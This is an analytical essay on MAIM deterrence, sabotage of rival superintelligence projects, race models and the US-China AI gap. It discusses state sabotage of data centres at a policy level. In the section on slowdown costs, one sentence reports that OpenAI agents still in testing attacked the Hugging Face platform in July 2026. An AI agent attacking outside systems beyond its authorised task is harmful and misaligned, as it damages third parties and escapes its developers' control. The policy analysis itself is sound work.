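A trailing state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the result, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it loses control, people in every country may suffer. A government that completely trusted American intentions would therefore still have to worry about an accident. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, points out that even allies would worry.

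Both dangers are greatest during what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of it while it ran. The paper notes that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Governments racing for superintelligence might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control, because losing the race would look just as bad to them.

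A rival that wanted to stop such a project would start with espionage, to find out what the leader was doing and where it was vulnerable. It could then try covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to spoil a training run, somewhat as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

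They also think the leader could not protect itself at an acceptable price. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

If all this is true, sabotage is likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The proposal is mainly a set of measures to keep the sabotage limited and predictable:

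- Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.
- They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.
- They would allow inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site complied.
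- They would improve their cyberattacks, so that nobody had to use missiles.
- They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.
- They would stop chip smuggling, to keep advanced AI away from governments and groups that might not respond to threats.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this standoff will delay superintelligence long enough for governments to agree on verification. They don't want the standoff to last for decades.

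### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates "mutual assured destruction", but MAIM is a threat to prevent rather than to retaliate. The trailing state acts when it decides that the leader's project has become too dangerous, without waiting for the leader to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, although sabotaging a project that is still months from success is closer to preventive attack.

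Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation under MAIM would be less reliable than in the nuclear case and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the nuclear comparison, replying that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and that a leader who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

MAIM could also restrain a leader long before its rivals catch up. The Soviet Union needed its own bombs and missiles before it could threaten American cities with nuclear weapons, but a country doesn't need advanced AI to sabotage someone else's. It needs only competent spies and hackers, and perhaps some missiles. Russia, for example, could take part in MAIM despite its weak AI industry.

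The leader has less to lose from a threat to stop its AI project than from a threat to retaliate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the state little reason not to try.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 5. If rivals threaten only to wreck the project, the leader should go ahead unless it thinks they have more than a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. If they would also punish the leader with a further loss of 50 whenever they wrecked it, the limit falls to about 63 per cent. A punishment that large might be an act of war, though, and avoiding war is much of the reason for MAIM.

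Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that rivals can aim the threat at the most dangerous methods. If the leader could instead use a slower method that rivals would tolerate, and this was worth 20 after costs, it should give up the faster method once the chance of sabotage exceeds 75 per cent. Rivals would still need to be good at sabotage, but they would not need to be almost perfect. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a leader that pressed on anyway would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

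### Seeing the decisive moment

A rival can only stop a dangerous project if it notices the project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects governments both to raise false alarms and to miss real advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips.

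Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold doubts that they predict progress well enough. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, at far lower cost than comparable American models, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some at several sites. He thinks Chinese spies have an easier time than American ones, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate.

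A faster recursion is harder for a rival to catch in time. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing a recursion. It would miss a six-month recursion about 12 per cent of the time and a two-month one 49 per cent of the time. A rival that does notice still needs time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also considers a timeline of months to years, and says China would probably have time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, though such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

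They also argue that poor visibility is a problem with the race itself, and that rivals would misread each other even without MAIM. This is true, but MAIM could make those errors more harmful. In Debs and Monteiro's model, states attack by mistake more often when they have less to lose by attacking. Similarly, better cyberattacks lower the risk that any one operation starts a war but encourage more operations on doubtful evidence.

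Covert sabotage may also go unnoticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because a saboteur's work can pass for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want rivals to use early sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far. An operation that the leader mistakes for a software bug can't do that. Engineers who know that sabotage is common may also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for a real bug.

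### Drawing a line

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives David Abecassis's own views rather than the institute's, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the "red line", the point at which a rival would respond. It must be impossible to take the forbidden action without crossing the line, the rival must be able to see a violation, and both sides must understand where the line is. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

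Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line for sabotage at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a rival could respond. A company could also approach the line gradually, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month, so that no particular month gives a rival a clear reason to act.

Moving the line back creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous research skills would also cover much ordinary progress. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, with further training or better tools, so test results may soon be out of date.

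Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But a rival that needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat cannot make a very convincing threat before it has them. It could threaten something easier to find, such as unrelated industries, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with a fairly vague line and make it clearer through regular talks.

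The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, and few would dispute that the attack was serious. A rival would have much less evidence for judging whether AI does 70 or 95 per cent of the research inside a private company. A vague threat of sabotage may well deter an obvious bid for dominance, such as a government project that publicly aims to build superintelligence first, but it would do less to restrain a company that moves towards the same result in small steps.

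Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Other governments could see these more easily, and stopping them would leave a wider margin for error. But countries would have to postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI, which would make the agreement harder to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary if a recursion turns out to be too fast.

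### How much delay sabotage would buy

Engineers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model as they go. Abecassis therefore expects them to notice most interference and return to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment run by different companies, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. Missile and drone strikes would also have to cover many targets. Stuxnet, the usual precedent for sabotage, missed most of the centrifuges at Natanz.

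He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept going, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small. If sabotage only delays the leader, he doubts that the threat would outweigh the hope of dominating the world.

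Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. Security is poor at most companies, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Better protection would take time and slow the leader down.

Delaying the leader may also help a rival more than Abecassis allows. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either China or the United States could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. If so, a rival could catch up just by slowing the leader down. For example, if the leader is six months ahead and each successful operation delays it by two months, three operations would close the gap, provided that the leader did not sabotage the rival in return.

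The leader probably would, as the exercises suggest, and then neither side gains much ground. In that case sabotage slows AI without leading either government to choose restraint.

### Whether the threat would cause a war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and fear that a government acting on poor intelligence would attack too early. Arnold describes how the fear of attack could reinforce itself. Each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has reason to attack first, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

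Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and that a country that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. They expect diplomatic norms to change as governments learn what superintelligence could do. They also argue that blocking sabotage might make war more likely. If Russia lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, it might prefer outright war.

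Their argument depends on what governments would do without MAIM. Rules for limited sabotage could reduce the damage if a leader close to superintelligence would provoke an attack anyway. But if most governments would otherwise live with the leader's advantage, encouraging them to prepare attacks adds a danger. Abecassis asks why there has been no visible sabotage or threat of it so far, apart from export controls, if sabotage is the natural response to a rival's progress. Governments may not yet take superintelligence seriously enough, or they may have kept their operations secret.

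A small example shows how two governments could end up sabotaging each other when neither wants that outcome. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and each side has an even chance, so each expects 5. Sabotage uses up 1 of the saboteur's value and raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent if the other side does nothing. The saboteur then expects 7 and its victim 2. If both sabotage, the odds return to even and each expects 4. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had done so.

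Suppose that any sabotage also brings a 20 per cent chance of a war in which each side would lose 20. A government that starts the sabotage then expects only 3, so it does better to hold back as long as the other side does. But if the other side has already started, the risk of war exists anyway, and joining in is still the better choice. Both peace and mutual sabotage can therefore last, depending on what each government expects of the other. Root (2026) analyses more detailed games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and concludes that shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

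This gives some support to Mazarr, who prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats. In the example, a threat does no good once each side believes the other will hold back, and it may weaken that belief.

### How likely an attack is

In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash rate the overall risk of war over AI as low, but they think it depends heavily on what leaders expect AGI to do. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting advantage to the first country that builds it.

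These expectations matter most together. If AGI brought explosive growth but rivals could copy it within months, a trailing state could wait. If the first country's advantage lasted but grew slowly, its rivals would have years to find allies, negotiate or catch up. An attack would also have to work well enough to be worth it, which is doubtful when the target is a large country with nuclear weapons.

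Most discussions of MAIM focus on a frightened follower, so the finding that the leader is more likely to attack is a useful correction. A leader that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and what it stood to lose, and it might have better weapons.

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND built to study this question. In the game, the United States and China compete to develop AGI and may use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow each other down. The researchers want to know when competitors resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The findings they published in April 2026 are only initial observations and hypotheses from the early games.

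Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe other RAND exercises on such a crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding about expectations.

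*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, in which players acted as senior advisers to the American president. They learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair weaknesses in software, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as a result. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. The evidence pointed to Beijing but did not prove its involvement.

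Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Some suggested stealing the model. The players knew little about what it could do, or even how far American models had progressed. They behaved much as MAIM predicts a trailing state would, although they represented a country that usually thinks of itself as the leader.

There were only six sessions, and no participant had to live with the consequences of a war. The scenario also presented the Chinese advantage as a fact, whereas real officials would first have to be persuaded of it. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that people who believe they are about to fall behind permanently will consider sabotage, but it provides very little evidence about how often they will come to believe this.

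In March 2026, during the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Amazon's cloud business said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. These sites served ordinary cloud customers, so the strikes are poor evidence that anyone would attack to stop a rival's AI research, but they do support the claim that data centres are hard to protect.

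Identifying an attacker may take longer when there is no open war. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which a Chinese influence campaign exploited American anger about AI and then led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond. A leader that cannot identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a saboteur does not need to be identified to deter the leader.

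### Two nuclear-armed rivals

Unlike in 1945, the leader and its closest follower both have nuclear weapons, which affects the follower's decision in two ways.

China's nuclear arsenal would give it some protection if the United States developed superintelligence first. China could still threaten American cities, so it might be able to accept second place. Its need to sabotage American projects depends partly on how much it trusts this deterrent. American nuclear weapons make a large attack on American data centres extremely dangerous. Covert sabotage is less risky, and governments that feel safe from nuclear war may be more willing to try it, as Rusk warned Kennedy in 1963.

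Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, and IAPS gives reasons to agree. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, which makes them hard to disable by cyberattack. To destroy the weapons themselves, perhaps with swarms of tiny drones, the leader would have to build and position a huge force before its rival noticed and acted.

However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large gap in AI could weaken mutual deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that AI might expose hidden submarines and launchers.

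Fearon has the stronger case for the near future, because the leader would have to trust an untested system enough to risk its cities on it. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, which they might not, the strongest motive for MAIM would largely disappear.

Nuclear weapons may not protect China from economic decline or new conventional weapons, and they cannot deter an accident. If the Chinese government feared that the United States would lose control of an AI system, it would have the same reason for sabotage however many missiles it had.

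### What the leader can do

A leader that fears sabotage can slow down, protect its projects, hide them or open them to inspection. Each choice affects how dangerous the projects look to a rival, how likely an attack is to succeed, or both.

Suppose that domination or disaster would be a loss of 100 for the rival. Its expected gain from attacking is 100 times the probability it assigns to that outcome, times the chance that an attack would prevent it. Suppose a major attack would also bring the rival a loss of 12, counting the risk of war. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

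| Leader's choice | Danger as the rival sees it | Chance an attack works | Gain from attacking | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 50% | 10 | No |
| Slow down | 10% | 50% | 5 | No |
| Harden, during construction | 30% | 50% | 15 | Yes |
| Harden, once finished | 30% | 20% | 6 | No |
| Conceal | 40% | 35% | 14 | Yes |
| Disclose a modest project | 5% | 80% | 4 | No |
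| Disclose a dangerous project | 40% | 80% | 32 | Yes |

Slowing down helps if the rival can see it and if it makes the project less dangerous, but it might also prolong an unstable period. In the Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so she thinks faster development could make the situation more stable. Her argument is less convincing if AGI arrives gradually, because the uncertainty would then continue afterwards. It is also less convincing if one side expects to lose everything when the uncertainty ends.

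Hardening is riskiest before it is complete, because the rival may take the work as proof of a bid for dominance and attack while it can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose fortified data centres for this reason. Frelinger and Mueller nevertheless recommend making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, though they do not present these measures as a way to win the race.

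The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A buried supercomputer for secret research might help the leader dominate others, but backup power and spare capacity for hospitals and banks would not. The leader could also start its projects early, before they frightened anyone, so that most of the work would be finished by the time a rival feared imminent superintelligence.

Concealment makes targets harder to find, but the rival may assume the worst about whatever it can't see. Arnold expects governments to spread false information that understates their progress, which is a rational way to avoid sabotage until the rival discovers the lie. After that, the rival would be unlikely to believe even a truthful claim to have stopped.

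Disclosure reassures a rival only if the facts disclosed are reassuring. Inspectors could also learn where to strike or how to build the same system. Arnold warns that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. An AI inspector that reported only a verdict could reduce this problem, but both governments would have to trust it. Arnold also objects that the tools may not exist until the race has passed important thresholds.

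None of these choices reliably prevents covert sabotage. If sabotage worked half as well as a major attack but cost the rival only 1, it would be worthwhile in every row of the table, including the one where the leader slows down. The threat of a major attack might persuade the leader to avoid an open bid for dominance. The threat of covert sabotage is less likely to restrain the leader, because it would expect to be sabotaged even if it held back.

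## Can the leader in AI slow down and stay ahead?

A leader that slows its AI research to make it safer gives up some of its lead. How much safety it can gain this way depends on the size of the lead, how much each side fears the other's success, and how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the first two of these into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

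Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader is therefore not worthwhile as long as

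s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | Anything above 0 | 0 | 100% |

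If the leader in the second row tried for a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.4 from undercutting it and only 0.3 from staying out. The leader's extra caution would therefore let a more reckless team win the race.

One unit of capability in the model is the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all saved a year, a seven-month lead would be about 0.58 units. That lead would allow complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but a safety level of only 0.58 at an enmity of 1. Nobody knows how much time adequate precautions would take, so a government can't use the formula to decide how fast to go.

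The model also simplifies by assuming one race with one winner, in which each equal increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. It assumes that the runner-up can see exactly how careful the leader is and that both agree about the danger. A runner-up that thought its own shortcuts were harmless would take them sooner. The teams in the model cannot negotiate, sabotage one another or submit to a regulator. Their capabilities are also fixed, so the runner-up learns nothing from the leader. That last assumption matters a great deal for China and the United States.

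Knowing more about one another can make the teams less safe. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 33 per cent. If each knows both, the chance rises to about 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead. Inspections meant to build trust could also increase the danger, although they might make possible the kind of agreement that the model rules out.

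### Spending the lead on safety

Armstrong and colleagues' formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use some of it for safety, since a larger lead allows more caution. But an open attempt to build an overwhelming lead may make the other side more afraid of losing. If the United States increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, and enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8 as a result, the safety level given by the formula would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

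*The Manhattan Trap* finds a related problem in the plan. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China might attack an American project that was clearly going to win. China would be less likely to attack if it thought it had a good chance of winning itself, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. Chinese spies could also erase the American lead by copying the work, but stopping them would give China more reason to use force.

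Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on the leader choosing safety when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intend, and they warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A government that has spent years trying to get ahead may keep finding reasons to delay giving up any of its lead.

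### When both sides would slow down

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would both prefer a slower pace. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, representing dangers such as a war or an AI that nobody can control.

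Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the outcome depends on whether this gain exceeds c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth 12. If c is 8, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both then end up with 62 instead of the 70 they would have had if neither had accelerated. If c is 20, neither wants to accelerate first, and both can stay at the slower pace. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, because it will face the danger either way.

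The two countries in this model are identical, so neither is the leader. Suppose instead that one leads, with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first when both go at the same pace, and that accelerating alone improves either country's chance by only 10 percentage points. Accelerating is then worth 6 to each country, which is less than a loss of 8, so both can hold back. A clear lead makes restraint easier for the follower as well as the leader, because neither can change the result much by accelerating.

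In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning an income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Mutual restraint then lasts if the slower pace brings in more income per round than acceleration does, by at least

(q / (1 − q)) × (value of accelerating alone − c)

With the values 12 and 8, the slower pace must yield an extra 0.44 per round when q is 10 per cent and an extra 4 when q is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless governments also come to see AGI as more dangerous.

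Root is more pessimistic about repetition. In his simplest game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons, or allowing a first strike makes the competition worse. Only the shared dangers mentioned earlier make cooperation possible.

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that they care most about survival. Such an advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, which is when developers would find AI hardest to control. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, even if it could win the race. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, because a government would race only if it expected its rival to race.

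Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Rough inspections might provide that much confidence. If each side got only 3 when both held back, the government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident.

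This conclusion depends on how dangerous the leader thinks its own project is. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If that government considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead unless holding back would reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent. A leader that was confident of controlling its AI might not be in a trust dilemma.

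### How far behind China is

*ChinaTalk*, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, published an article on what would happen if American companies slowed down. According to the estimates it uses, Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The lower figure comes mostly from the research institute Epoch AI, which finds an average lag of about seven months. Epoch measures the lag using public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead.

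The higher figure draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, the processing power available for training and running AI, as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. This should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch measured.

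ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only part of what China gains from following the leader. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that is a few months behind can buy training data after the price has fallen and skip methods that have already failed elsewhere. It may also steal new techniques or hear about them from researchers.

The match between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and the result depends heavily on how compute is counted. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts a leading American laboratory's compute at only about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months, and a 3.5-fold advantage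 is worth about six. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation would leave no American lead, but Epoch's measurements indicate that Chinese companies haven't caught up. The 16-fold and 3.5-fold ratios probably compare different groups of companies. Still, the 13-month figure comes from a rough model, and I would not treat it as a measurement.

The gap may also have changed over time. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, put it at three to six months in May 2025. Two months later, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected it to widen as American controls on chip exports took effect. A gap of seven months fits that forecast, but the estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have widened. In the ChinaTalk podcast discussion *Kimi and Xi*, one speaker says the United States had been pulling further ahead for months until the Chinese model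 Kimi K3 appeared and made American researchers "a little bit afraid".

Sources disagree about how far China trails the United States in programming, which matters because AI research is mostly software work. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a large American lead in coding agents (systems that write and test software on their own) that does not seem to be shrinking. ChinaTalk considers this the area where China is closest to the United States and has copied the most. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies could automate their research sooner than the average gap implies.

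Chinese and American laboratories also copy each other. *America First*, a newsletter article, notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now rely on, and suggests that their contributions are hard to separate. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that Chinese laboratories lag partly because they are waiting for access to data and other inputs, not necessarily because their research is worse. If so, an American slowdown might also delay some of the inputs that Chinese companies are waiting for.

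American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which should test these estimates. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users may have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But Chinese companies can still buy access through resellers, and they can learn from the code a model writes even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences work and IFP is right, the gap should grow noticeably over the next year or so.

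### What a slowdown would cost

According to ChinaTalk, governments could slow AI in two ways. They could limit how much compute companies use for research, or how much they use AI to automate it. Or they could make companies test new models for longer before releasing them.

Waiting longer to release models would barely reduce the United States' lead. If Chinese companies gain about six months by following American models, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies have nothing new to learn from during that time. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because research inside the American companies continues at full speed. The delay would also do little to prevent accidents during development, such as the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were still being tested.

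Limiting research is a more serious sacrifice, but Parrack thinks the United States can make it and stay ahead. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only national security. He thinks the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as its rival does research about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery. With that advantage, a leading American laboratory could match a Chinese one using less than a third of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would still gain ground and could spend the remaining 43 per cent of its compute on safety and security.

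Parrack's estimate and the seven-month gap together give a rough idea of how different degrees of slowdown would affect the American lead. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory working alone would advance at 53 per cent of the current American speed (1 divided by 1.9), that it makes up the difference by copying, and that it copies less as the gap narrows because there is less to copy. Suppose also that research speed depends on compute in the same way at every scale.

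| Share of its research compute the leader keeps | Research speed | Lead it eventually settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 7 months |
| 81% | 90% | 5.5 months |
| 65% | 80% | 4 months |
| 50% | 70% | 2.5 months |
| 29% | 53% | None |

(The last column measures the lead in months of progress at the original American speed.) In this example the lead shrinks slowly. After a cut to 65 per cent, the leader would take about ten months to lose half of the three months it would eventually give up. Under IFP's relation between compute and capability, halving the leader's compute would similarly shorten its lead by a little over three months.

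If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could give up a third or even half of its research compute and stay ahead, but would lose its lead if it gave up three-quarters. ChinaTalk also concludes that limits on compute would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. The common assumption that China would continue at the same speed and overtake the United States is probably wrong for a moderate slowdown. But the estimates could be wrong in several ways.

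Theft is the most obvious threat to the lead. Parrack accepts that the American lead is illusory if China can steal finished models or the methods behind them, and that the companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. He presents this as another argument for pacing, because companies need time to improve security. But slowing down would reduce the risk of theft only if companies used the time to do so.

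The follower may also need much less compute than the leader. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other laboratories also quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own. Knowing that a result is possible makes it much easier to reproduce. These examples show that a leader can't keep a discovery to itself for long, but not that a follower can make the next one first. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods sooner.

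The American advantage in compute depends on chips that China cannot yet make. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese chipmakers to remain behind through 2028, but warns that China could produce a significant number of chips if the United States enforces its export controls poorly. This risk matters more the longer a slowdown lasts. York's argument that the United States could safely have delayed the hydrogen bomb likewise relied on its ability to catch up quickly.

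Slowing down while staying ahead is hardest when AI systems do the research themselves. A compute advantage should then matter more, because extra chips can run more AI researchers. But limits on automated research would keep the leader from using that advantage. The estimates above also come from a period when people did most of the research. If automation makes progress much faster, a follower that automates fully could cover a seven-month gap in far less than seven months.

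Compute would still be useful to the United States if China caught up in model quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees and observes that a country with ten times the compute can deploy about ten times as many. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relies on a tenfold American advantage.

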